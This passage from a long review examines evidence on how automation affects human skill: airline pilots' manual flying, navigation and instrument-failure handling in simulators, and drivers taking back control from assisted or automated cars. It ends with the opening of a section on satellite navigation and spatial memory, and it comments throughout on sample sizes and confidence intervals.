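The size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 1.8 to 45, and even that is too narrow because it treats the 64 assignments as independent when each pilot flew four of them. Pilots on raw data lost the autothrottle as well as the flight director, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of losing each. Setting the thrust by hand during a steep change from descent to climb could account for many of the speed errors.

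Speed errors during the arrival didn't follow the same pattern. Pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot on, 11 with only the flight director and autothrottle, and 7 on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant, but Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

"Mostly intact" therefore fairly describes how these pilots held a course by hand, but it overstates how well they controlled speed. In Ebbatson's Boeing 737 study, recent practice was also most clearly linked to speed control.

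### Navigating by radio beacon

In the second part, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach by VOR. The approach had a minimum descent altitude, the lowest a pilot may go without seeing the runway, and a missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see it has to climb away on a published heading.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the VOR station and inbound course | 1 of 16 |
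| Fly to the station | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum descent altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed all of this without an error. Going below the minimum altitude is probably the most dangerous of these mistakes, because in cloud that limit keeps the aircraft clear of the ground.

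Seven pilots made errors at the missed approach point. Four of them passed two nautical miles or more to the east of it because they had earlier failed to set the final approach course. The other three announced the point at least three miles too early or too late.

The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet, far too much to be explained by clumsy flying. Four pilots read a descent on the chart and said the new altitude aloud, but never started down. They knew they had to descend and had the skill to do it, but didn't notice when it was time to begin.

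The pilots still remembered how to work the VOR equipment. They made 2 errors in 32 attempts at tuning the station and flying to it, but 20 in 64 on the last four tasks in the table. Casner and colleagues traced the more serious errors to pilots failing to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

A pilot who has not tuned a station has no guidance, so the need to tune one is obvious. But when the pilot should change course or descend, the needle may still show a steady indication for the old course. Gardlin and Sitterley's explanation of forgetting predicts trouble at this point.

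The flight management computer normally does this work. Without it, Casner told the news service Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." Casner called this "flat-out intellectual work" and said the more worrying problems appeared there.

### Had the pilots lost the skill?

Skill decay is a plausible explanation for the navigation errors. All 16 pilots said they had once received considerable training with VORs, so they had probably learned the skill. The beacons and receivers worked, so the pilots had a usable fallback. They also knew they were navigating by VOR, unlike a crew whose computer fails without warning during a quiet cruise.

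The main weakness is that nobody knows how well these pilots navigated before they stopped practising. VOR navigation demands more of a pilot than following a computer's route, and pilots made mistakes with it even when they used it every day. A comparison group of pilots who still flew by VOR each week would have shown how many errors to expect from someone in practice. Without that group, 6 wrong headings out of 16 could reflect a large loss of skill or hardly any.

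The set-up probably also raised the number of errors. The airport was unfamiliar to most of the pilots, and on a real flight the copilot might well have asked why the aircraft was still 4,000 feet too high.

Sixteen pilots are also too few to give precise error rates. The 7 who misjudged the missed approach point make up 44% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 70%. The pilots were volunteers, so they may not have been typical of 747 crews.

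Years without practice had probably made at least some of these pilots worse at keeping track of a flight, but the experiment gives little idea of how much.

### Three instrument failures with the warnings off

In the third part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings from the 747-400's alerting system and then introduced three faults. First, the participant's altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude. Then the participant's heading indicator showed a false heading. In both cases, other instruments still read correctly. Finally, the researchers blocked the system that measures air pressure outside the aircraft, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

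| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or came near a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots were very good at noticing that something was odd but had more trouble responding to it. The 12 who followed the faulty altimeter ignored the flight director and drifted more than 300 feet off their altitude, which set off an alert. They included all five pilots who did not look at another altimeter and 7 of the 11 who did, so a cross-check was not enough to prevent the error. Some of those seven may have looked only after the alert sounded.

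The airspeed failure had the most serious consequences. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stick shaker went off, shaking the control column to warn that the wings were close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13.

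Nearly all of the pilots eventually worked out that the airspeed was unreliable. No airspeed indicator was correct, so they had to stop trusting a basic instrument and fly by pitch and thrust. The repeated warnings suggest that many were slow to do this or kept going back to the false readings.

Skill decay is a less convincing explanation for these results than for the navigation errors. Pilots who practised with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better on any of the three failures, although they should have if lack of practice were the cause. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, many pilots may never have learned a general method for diagnosing unfamiliar ones.

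The missing warnings may also partly explain the pilots' slow response. They had good reason to expect the alerting system to flag a failed instrument, so when it showed no warning, they had some reason to doubt that a failure had occurred. Bainbridge had worried about this kind of expectation when she pointed out that someone must notice if an alarm fails. Pilots of older aircraft without such a system might have looked at the second altimeter sooner, but the experiment didn't include any.

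### The link with wandering thoughts

Automation can give pilots more time to follow the flight, but they were bad at following it without the automation. Casner and colleagues think this depends on whether pilots spend that time checking the computer's work or letting their minds wander.

To test this, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, using the same method as Casner and Schooler's experiment. In the hand-flying part, thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of answers with the autopilot on, 12% with only the flight director and autothrottle, and 7% on raw data. In the navigation part, such thoughts made up 20% of answers with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

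Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation between pilots that is statistically associated with unrelated thoughts, about 31% for navigation errors and 58% for stall warnings.

With only 16 pilots, both figures could be far off.

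| Unrelated thoughts compared with | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Share of differences, across that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors | 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.83 | 1% to 68% |
| Stall warnings | 0.76 | 0.42 to 0.91 | 18% to 83% |

The intervals come from the standard formula for correlations, which assumes that both measures are roughly bell-shaped, but the counts of stall warnings were not. Half of the pilots had two or fewer, while three had ten or more and could strongly affect the result. Casner and colleagues also looked for links with performance across the failures, but report a significant one only for airspeed.

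Even if the correlations are real, they don't show that a habit of inattention caused the skills to decline. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might have both thought about other things and missed a turn. Some pilots may also be less careful in general. The researchers measured thoughts and errors in the same sessions, so they could not tell which came first over a career.

One result fits their explanation a little better. They found no significant link between unrelated thoughts and hand-flying errors, whereas a generally careless pilot should do worse at everything. However, large hand-flying errors were so rare that a link would have been hard to detect.

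In the separate experiment by Casner and Schooler, automation freed many pilots to think further ahead. This fits these results if most pilots use the spare time well and a minority do not. To find out whether monitoring the computer closely protects navigation skill, researchers would need to record how closely pilots monitor it and then test their unaided navigation years later.

### Pilots who had stopped flying

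A later study included a comparison group but addressed a different question. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested 24 airline pilots for *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Eight pilots were current, eight had last flown their airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown it 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the other half flew a Boeing 737 simulator.

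The pilots flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven scenarios, starting with the paperwork and ending with the landing. After each scenario, the researchers asked them what they had been thinking and why they had acted as they did, and compared their answers with video and simulator recordings.

Knowledge of the automation was the most easily lost. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but could not remember which page of the flight management computer held it. They also had trouble with the modes of the autopilot and autothrottle. However, they still knew how their aircraft performed, what a normal flight profile looked like and where the high ground was around Phoenix.

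Three of the eight pilots in the longest-absent group forgot to switch on the flight director before take-off. One noticed within seconds. The other two took 10 to 15 seconds to notice and then could not find the switch. One Airbus pilot who could not sort out the automation disconnected it and flew by hand. Falling back on manual flying in this way is nearly the reverse of automation dependency.

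Lubold and colleagues concluded that the mental skills of collecting information, putting it together and estimating seemed more fragile than prediction, planning and communication. The differences were mostly small. For example, when air traffic control asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet within two minutes, pilots in the group that had been away longest were 5 to 8 seconds slower to act. Boeing pilots who had been away also took about nine minutes longer to brief the flight and set up the cockpit, though the Airbus groups did not differ significantly.

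Pilots who had been away for 6 to 12 months waited longest after take-off before engaging the autopilot. Some said they wanted to fly manually because they had been away, and felt confident doing so. Pilots who had been away longer engaged it earlier and said they were less confident. This is only a hint, because each group had just four pilots of each aircraft type and results varied widely within most groups. The pilots' explanations do show why an early switch to the autopilot is poor evidence that a pilot can't fly without it.

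### Half of the pilots got the hold wrong

In one scenario, air traffic control told the pilots to wait in a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped path around a fixed point. The pilots had to enter the pattern in the flight management computer and correct the inbound course that the computer filled in, which did not match the chart. All 24 pilots appeared to check the pattern on their display, but 12 had entered it wrongly.

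| Group | Entered the hold wrongly |
|---|---|
| Current pilots | 3 of 8 |
| Away 6 to 12 months | 6 of 8 |
| Away 12 to 24 months | 3 of 8 |

The pilots who had been away longest did exactly as well as the current pilots, which suggests that time away was not the main cause. Some pilots realised their mistake only when the researchers asked how they had checked the entry. These pilots said that on a real flight they would expect the other pilot to catch the mistake.

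Three of eight current airline pilots made a significant navigation error while using equipment they worked with all the time. This matters when interpreting the 747 experiment, because an error rate of 30% or 40% in a simulator does not by itself show that a skill has faded.

### The same pilots five months later

Eleven of the pilots who were no longer flying for an airline returned after about five months and flew slightly altered versions of the scenarios. Lubold and colleagues could therefore compare each pilot's earlier and later performance, which the researchers who studied manual flying had not done.

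Some of the pilots had got worse at preparation. The Airbus pilots took 5.6 minutes longer on average to review the flight documents, two pilots set the wrong altimeter pressure, and three chose the wrong flap setting, though they noticed before take-off. Their handling of the take-off barely changed. Ten of the eleven flew a stable final approach, and the other had to abandon the landing because the flaps were not set in time.

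Of the six returning pilots who had entered the hold wrongly the first time, four got it right the second time, apparently because they remembered the earlier session. Practice from the first test could therefore hide some of the pilots' loss of skill.

One piece of evidence from the second visit is unreliable. The researchers changed the climb request to a climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes. They reported that three of the five pilots who accepted it had calculated the climb rate wrongly, and took this as a possible sign that estimation skills had faded. But their report gives the height difference as 5,000 feet and the answer as 1,666 feet a minute, when the difference is 6,000 feet and the answer is 2,000. Unless the starting altitude is a misprint, a pilot who gave the right answer would not have matched the researchers' figure.

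Age is a larger problem for the comparison between groups, because slower recall could come from age as well as from lack of practice. The current pilots averaged about 53, compared with 63 for those away for 6 to 12 months and 65 for the longest-absent group. Sixty-five was the mandatory retirement age for US airline pilots at the time, so many of the absent pilots had probably retired. The researchers also calculated that they would need 32 pilots for adequate statistical power, and treated their statistics as secondary to what they observed.

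The main limitation here is that the study examined absence from flying. All three groups had flown highly automated airliners, so comparing them can't show what automation does to skill. The study also didn't include system failures or VOR navigation. Its results do make it more believable that an experienced pilot can forget mental routines within a year or two. VOR navigation is one such routine, and many working pilots have gone much longer than that without using it.

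### A randomised test of automation

To isolate the effect of automation, researchers need to decide who uses it. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) did this with Iowa State University students who had never planned a flight.

Volz first interviewed pilots about flight planning. They thought calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to fade. They generally preferred to let software do the exact calculation, but said a good pilot keeps a rough answer in mind. Someone who can no longer estimate the fuel for a trip may not notice that a mistyped distance has produced an absurd figure.

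In the experiment, the students worked out headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel. One problem gave a course of 300 degrees, an airspeed of 165 knots and a 38-knot wind from 240 degrees. The wind comes from 60 degrees to the left of the course, which produces a crosswind of 33 knots (38 × sin 60°) and a headwind of 19 knots (38 × cos 60°). To cancel the crosswind, the pilot must point the aircraft about 11.5 degrees to the left of the course, a heading of 288.5 degrees. That leaves 162 knots of airspeed along the course, and subtracting the headwind gives a ground speed of about 143 knots.

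Volz randomly assigned 59 students to three groups, and they attended five sessions, two weeks apart. The manual method used an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use for flight calculations, and the automated method used a tablet computer.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| Alternating | Manual | Automated | Manual | Automated | Manual |
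| Automation | Manual | Automated | Automated | Automated | Manual |

The automation group's performance declined most, and its members reported the highest workload. The manual group declined least and had the lowest workload, with the alternating group in between. Volz concluded that using the automation was not enough to maintain the skill.

This is stronger evidence of cause than anything from the airline simulators because the students were randomly assigned to their methods. The groups should therefore have started out roughly similar in age, ability and enthusiasm for manual work. Thirteen students dropped out before the end, which could have upset that balance.

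The experiment also suggests that people may not keep a skill by watching a computer use it. The automation group kept working on the same kinds of problems for three sessions, but entering numbers and reading off answers was a poor substitute for solving them. Checking a flight management computer against a chart takes more thought, so it might preserve more skill.

These students are very different from airline captains. They had one session of manual practice before switching to the tablet, and people forget a skill much faster when they have learned it only briefly. Doing an E6-B calculation at a desk is also quite different from keeping track of a moving aircraft.

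The manual group got three more practice sessions than the automation group, and beginners usually improve with practice. Volz also did not include a group that did no flight planning between the first and last sessions. The results therefore show that practising with the tablet was worse than practising by hand, but not whether it was worse or better than not practising at all.

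## Experiments on drivers taking back control

Volz took software away from students who had used it for weeks and measured what they could still do by hand. Driving researchers have rarely run similar experiments. They have mostly studied the takeover itself, and have found that some people respond late or badly even though they regularly drive manually.

### The steps of a takeover

With conditional automation, a takeover normally begins when the system detects something it cannot handle, such as a crash blocking the lane. The car sounds an alarm or shows a message, and the driver then has a limited time, which researchers call the time budget, before the car reaches the problem.

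To take back control, a driver who has been watching a video has to look up at the road, put their hands on the wheel, work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake or steer. The driver then starts to brake or steer, and the takeover lasts until the car is past the obstacle and moving at a steady speed in its lane. These steps overlap, and the driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands the scene.

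With assisted driving, the car may give no warning that the driver needs to take over. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish a silent failure, in which the system stops working as intended, from a system limitation, a situation it was never designed to handle. An object in the lane may be a limitation described in the car's manual. In either case, the driver has to notice the problem unprompted. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of an unannounced malfunction, reports an upper limit of 1.74 seconds for drivers' steering reaction time.

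Researchers use different endpoints when they measure takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Other researchers measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. That time hardly varies between situations, probably because reaching for the controls is close to a reflex.

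### How long drivers take

An analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so the average is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow.

The review also lists results from experiments by Körber, Li, Yoon and their colleagues. The table gives some of these results, with standard deviations showing how much drivers differed.

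| Experiment | Situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber | Younger drivers, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Körber | Younger drivers, dense traffic, no other task | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Körber | Younger drivers, dense traffic, phone conversation | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Körber | Older drivers, dense traffic, no other task | 3.41 s | 1.39 s |
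| Li | Younger drivers, reading, no urgency | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Li | Older drivers, reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
| Yoon | Watching video, visual warning only | 2.42 s | 1.09 s |
| Yoon | Watching video, visual warning and vibration | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |

Traffic delayed drivers' takeovers more than a phone conversation did. Older drivers took longer to take over in Li's experiment but not in Körber's. The review lists 23 influences on takeover time, including fatigue, trust and the type of warning. The effect of any one of them is hard to isolate because the experiments differ in many ways.

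Körber used a time budget of 7 seconds, which is common in this research. In dense traffic, a driver on the phone who was two standard deviations slower than average would first act after about 6.1 seconds, leaving less than a second to avoid the obstacle.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, they took an average of 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seems, so a slow response to an early warning isn't evidence of a weak driver.

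Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking back control. Across ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds and had an average of 6 seconds of the recommended budget left, so most of the time was for the manoeuvre. But drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms. The review proposes that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, but nobody has yet measured how large the buffer should be across different drivers and situations.

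### Why a quick response can be a poor one

A driver startled by an alarm can brake hard before checking whether another car is close behind. This counts as a fast takeover. The driver may stay well clear of the obstacle but still force the following driver into an emergency stop. When drivers have little time to take over, they tend to respond early but drive poorly.

When people drive manually, they look where they want to go and their hands follow. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link between gaze and steering breaks down when the car steers, because the driver's gaze no longer controls anything. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to take over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle. They deviated further sideways and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

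Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) examined the speed and quality of takeovers separately in a simulator experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Each of the 57 drivers took over nine times, 7 seconds before they would reach a crash on a motorway. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task given to the drivers. They trained a statistical model on 466 takeovers to see which information best predicted performance.

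Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. A driver can therefore see a crash ahead, react promptly and still have too much to do to change lanes smoothly.

This experiment has very little bearing on long periods of inattention, because each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the session started and the drivers knew to expect one. The link between spare capacity and quality may also arise partly because the drivers rated both measures themselves, though the researchers found a similar pattern in the cars' recorded paths.

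### Takeovers in ordinary driving

On real roads, drivers often take over without any request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) contains the largest detailed record of this, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using assisted driving. The recordings cover 2,585 drives in 99 car models, mostly in North America.

The researchers made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. All the recordings came from software based on openpilot, an open-source driving assistance system. Openpilot had been driving the car in about a third of the takeovers, while in the rest it only recorded as the manufacturer's own system drove. The researchers kept the ten seconds before and after each moment the assistance switched off, with video of the road and data on the pedals, steering, speed and distance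 to the vehicle ahead.

| What was happening | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a traffic light or sign | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 |

About 60% of the takeovers came with a turn, a stop or a lane change, most of which the driver had presumably planned. Wang and Zhou excluded these takeovers and analysed 6,206 from the first row. The categories are approximate, since a second labelling of 325 clips agreed with the first only 79% of the time.

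Drivers seem to have started most of the takeovers analysed. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the action began before the assistance switched off. The typical gap between the two was only 0.08 seconds, which makes sense because pressing the brake usually switches the assistance off.

The driver may also have switched off the assistance in some of the other 34.4% of cases, since pressing the cancel button first leaves no trace on the pedals or wheel. Such small time differences also depend on how each car records its signals. Even a driver who steered first may not have meant to take over. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching the assistance off by accident while moving the wheel to prove that they were holding it. Others said the car had switched it off because they weren't paying attention.

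The evidence is clearer for a smaller group of 308 takeovers, in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the driver had not touched the controls in the three seconds before it began closing in. The driver braked first in 209 of these cases, and the recordings contain no driver input in only 12.

### What happened after the driver stepped in

Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by how fast that gap is shrinking. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

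In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The researchers estimate that the car typically took about 2.1 seconds to stop gaining or return to its earlier margin, and that it did so within five seconds in about three-quarters of cases.

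Even good braking can produce these figures, so they do not necessarily mean that drivers made things worse. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*². It rises only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*, which is 1.25 metres per second squared in the example above. If *b* is 1 metre per second squared, the driver stops closing on the vehicle ahead after five seconds, with 7.5 metres to spare, but time to collision still dips from 4 seconds to just under 3.9 before it recovers.

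Drivers also tend to step in when a situation is getting worse, so some further decline is likely whatever they do. The study has no matching group of people who had been driving manually, and it can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

Some evidence suggests that these drivers were watching the road. Wang and Zhou used 822 cases to model how people brake after a takeover, then used the model to estimate how a human would have driven in the second before it. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than a human would have, according to the model. This information improved predictions only slightly, but it is consistent with drivers noticing that the car is braking too late and stepping in.

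The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous-looking takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the car's data omitted the vehicle visible in the video, showed it late or didn't match the video. After the driver took over, time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of the 323 cases, and in 17% the car braked harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity.

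The recordings start from a takeover, so they cannot be used to measure how often drivers should have taken over and didn't. They therefore omit some of the worst failures of attention, which are more likely to turn up in crash investigations. People who install openpilot may also understand the limits of driving assistance better than most drivers.

### Where simulators and roads differ

Simulator experiments and road recordings differ most in what starts the takeover. In a simulator, researchers usually send a request and time the response, so every driver faces the same hazard with the same warning. On the road with assisted driving, the driver often decides when to act, and there may be no alarm to time the reaction from. The openpilot recordings therefore can't confirm or contradict the 2.72-second average.

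Drivers seem to take back control faster in real automated cars than in simulators. The review cites 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, in which drivers took about 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the time reported in the research literature. The difference is probably due more to the drivers than to the setting. Manufacturers' drivers are likely to be trained and watching the road, while many simulator participants are reading or doing a puzzle.

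It is also unclear how well simulators predict the quality of driving after a takeover. According to *Automation Aftereffects*, a test-track study with 17 drivers, simulator researchers have found that drivers respond later and make more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automated driving, and these effects seem to worsen with longer periods of automation. When that study began, nobody knew how far this applied to real cars. Simulators let researchers create dangerous situations, but drivers face no physical risk and may not feel the car's movement.

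### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

In test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), some drivers crashed even though they were looking at the road. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees, had to supervise a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly while it followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead.

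The car braked by itself for the first 30 participants but did nothing for the other 76, of whom 21 (28%) crashed. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 39%. The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, and some drivers received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Obstacle | Hands-on-wheel reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
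| Inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |
| Rubbish bag | No | 9 of 31 |
| Rubbish bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |

All 76 drivers had read or heard beforehand that the car had limitations and that they were responsible for stepping in. Sixty had also received training that specifically covered objects in the road. The information, training and reminders did not prevent the crashes.

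Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed the recordings of the same 76 drivers. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away".

Victor and colleagues called this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and the other 25 avoided the obstacle. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

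Attention also played some part. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. But in the larger of the two experiments, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. In an analysis of the same drivers, 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the half-hour drive. A driver who has been looking elsewhere may see the obstacle in time but be less able to predict what the car will do.

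Skill decay is a very unlikely explanation for why these drivers did not steer around the bag in time. Volvo recruited only people who had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year, and half an hour of automation is far too short for someone to forget how to do it.

The 28% is not a crash rate for real traffic. The participants knew they were in a test, a safety driver sat in the back seat, and the lead car was the only other traffic. Some participants reasoned that hitting the obstacle would probably be harmless. The car also ran software made for the experiment.

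### After weeks or months of automation

To find out whether automation erodes driving skill, researchers would need to test people's manual driving, have some use automation for months while others drive as usual, and then test everyone again. No published study seems to have done this.

Several studies have followed drivers for days or weeks, but they mainly measured attention and behaviour while the automation was on. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a US trial in which ten people drove a Volvo with assisted driving for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* applied the same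 analysis to 29 more drivers. Both studies measured behaviour while the automation was on, so neither can show whether the drivers had become worse at driving without it.

McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, came closer to the right design. They had 30 people drive on two interstate highways with and without assistance, then repeat the drives after six weeks of daily practice with the system. They studied workload and engagement, as did the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) and the University of Utah in a related project. A similar schedule with tests of steering and hazard response would have addressed skill, although six weeks is a short time for an experienced driver to forget much.

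In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had 49 drivers make the same simulated commute with conditional automation on five consecutive days. According to The Press and Journal, drivers took hold of the wheel later as the week went on, sometimes after the car had already handed back control. On the fourth day, the car entered heavy fog and gave them 10 seconds to take over. Their driving then improved, probably because the emergency had made them more alert. Taking the wheel later may indicate growing complacency, but it does not show that the drivers had become less able to drive.

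### Research on driver deskilling

Researchers in Salzburg and Luxembourg have asked more directly about lasting skill loss. In *You never forget how to drive*, Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues (2016) examined how drivers gain and lose skills as cars become automated. SECAN-Lab's questionnaire for the research, *Driver Questionniares*, was meant for frequent drivers and people who had returned to driving after a long break. Its purpose was to find out which skills disappear and how quickly.

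*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an online study in which initially acquiring skills had a larger effect than losing them. This agrees with the broader finding that well-learned skills last longer. But the study was not a driving test, and a break from driving is only a rough substitute for years of driving with automation.

The Salzburg group also ran a simulator test, described in the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Autonomous cars require good car drivers* (2018). Two groups took over from an automated car, then repeated the test after six weeks in which only one group kept practising. The results were still being analysed at the time. Even a clear difference between the groups would mainly show that practising takeovers makes people better at them, not whether automation makes them worse at driving.

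*Effect of driving experience and driving inactivity on young driver's hazard mitigation* (Upahita, Wong and Lum, 2018) provides some indirect evidence from Singapore, where cars are so expensive that many people with licences seldom drive. The researchers tested 91 people in a simulator and found that active drivers responded to hazards faster than inactive ones. The inactive group included both novices and people who had stopped driving. Because the study compared different people at one time, some of the difference could be due to inactive drivers never having fully developed their skills.

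Users of assisted driving get much more practice than these inactive drivers. The openpilot recordings contain thousands of turns, stops and lane changes for which drivers took back control, so they were still practising some of the harder parts of driving. They got less practice at staying in lane and keeping a safe distance, but these are continuous control skills, which people forget slowly. An experienced driver who uses assistance on motorways may therefore lose little skill in basic car control. The effect on noticing hazards early is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the driver keeps watching the road.

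People who learn to drive with assistance could face a larger problem, because they may never learn some skills in the first place. In the Singapore study, licence training seemed to do little to prepare people for hazards, while experience on the road mattered a great deal. New drivers may gain much less of this experience if the car keeps its lane and distance for them during their first few years. This is only an inference, since none of these studies compared new drivers with and without assistance.

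## Studies of how satellite navigation affects drivers' spatial memory

Drivers who follow turn-by-turn navigation still practise steering, braking and watching the traffic, but they get little practice at finding their way. Some researchers have compared people guided along a route with people who found it themselves, and others have tested whether habitual users of satellite navigation do worse without it. People often learn less about a route when a device guides them. The evidence that years of guidance reduce a person's general ability to navigate is much weaker, and the best-known long-term study retested only 13 people.

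### A mental map or a list of turns

A driver who visits the same hospital every week can remember the way as a list: left at the petrol station, second right, straight on at the roundabout. Psychologists call this stimulus-response learning, because each sight triggers a turn. The driver can also use a cognitive map, which holds knowledge such as that the hospital is north of the river and a little east of the railway station.

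A driver going to a hospital can follow a memorised list of turns or use a cognitive map. On an ordinary day both work, and the list takes less thought. If a road on the route is closed, however, the list doesn't include an alternative, while a driver with a cognitive map knows roughly where the hospital is and which other streets lead there. The map is just as useful if a navigation device fails halfway. A driver who has only followed the device's instructions may not even remember the list, because the device stored it and announced one turn at a time.

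Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, explain that navigating by cognitive map relies on the hippocampus, which people also need to remember events. Navigating by a list of turns relies on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to one system impairs only the kind of learning that depends on it. A healthy person can use both systems, and *The Complex Nature of Hippocampal-Striatal Interactions in Spatial Navigation* suggests that the brain may switch between them during a single journey.

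Following spoken instructions is much like working through a list of turns, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy users of satellite navigation to rely more on such lists even without a device.

### What people learn from a guided route

Jarrett (2008), in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet*, describes an early experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues. They asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two used a mobile phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and the other 21 first walked each route with a researcher and then found their own way.

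In a study by Ishikawa and colleagues, GPS users stopped more often, walked further and moved more slowly than map users. They were also worse at drawing the routes and pointing back to the start than people who had first walked the routes with a researcher. The researchers thought that unfamiliar technology and small screens explained part of the result, and both matter less today. They also suggested that GPS users looked at the screen instead of their surroundings, which is still a problem for pedestrians but less so for drivers listening to spoken directions.

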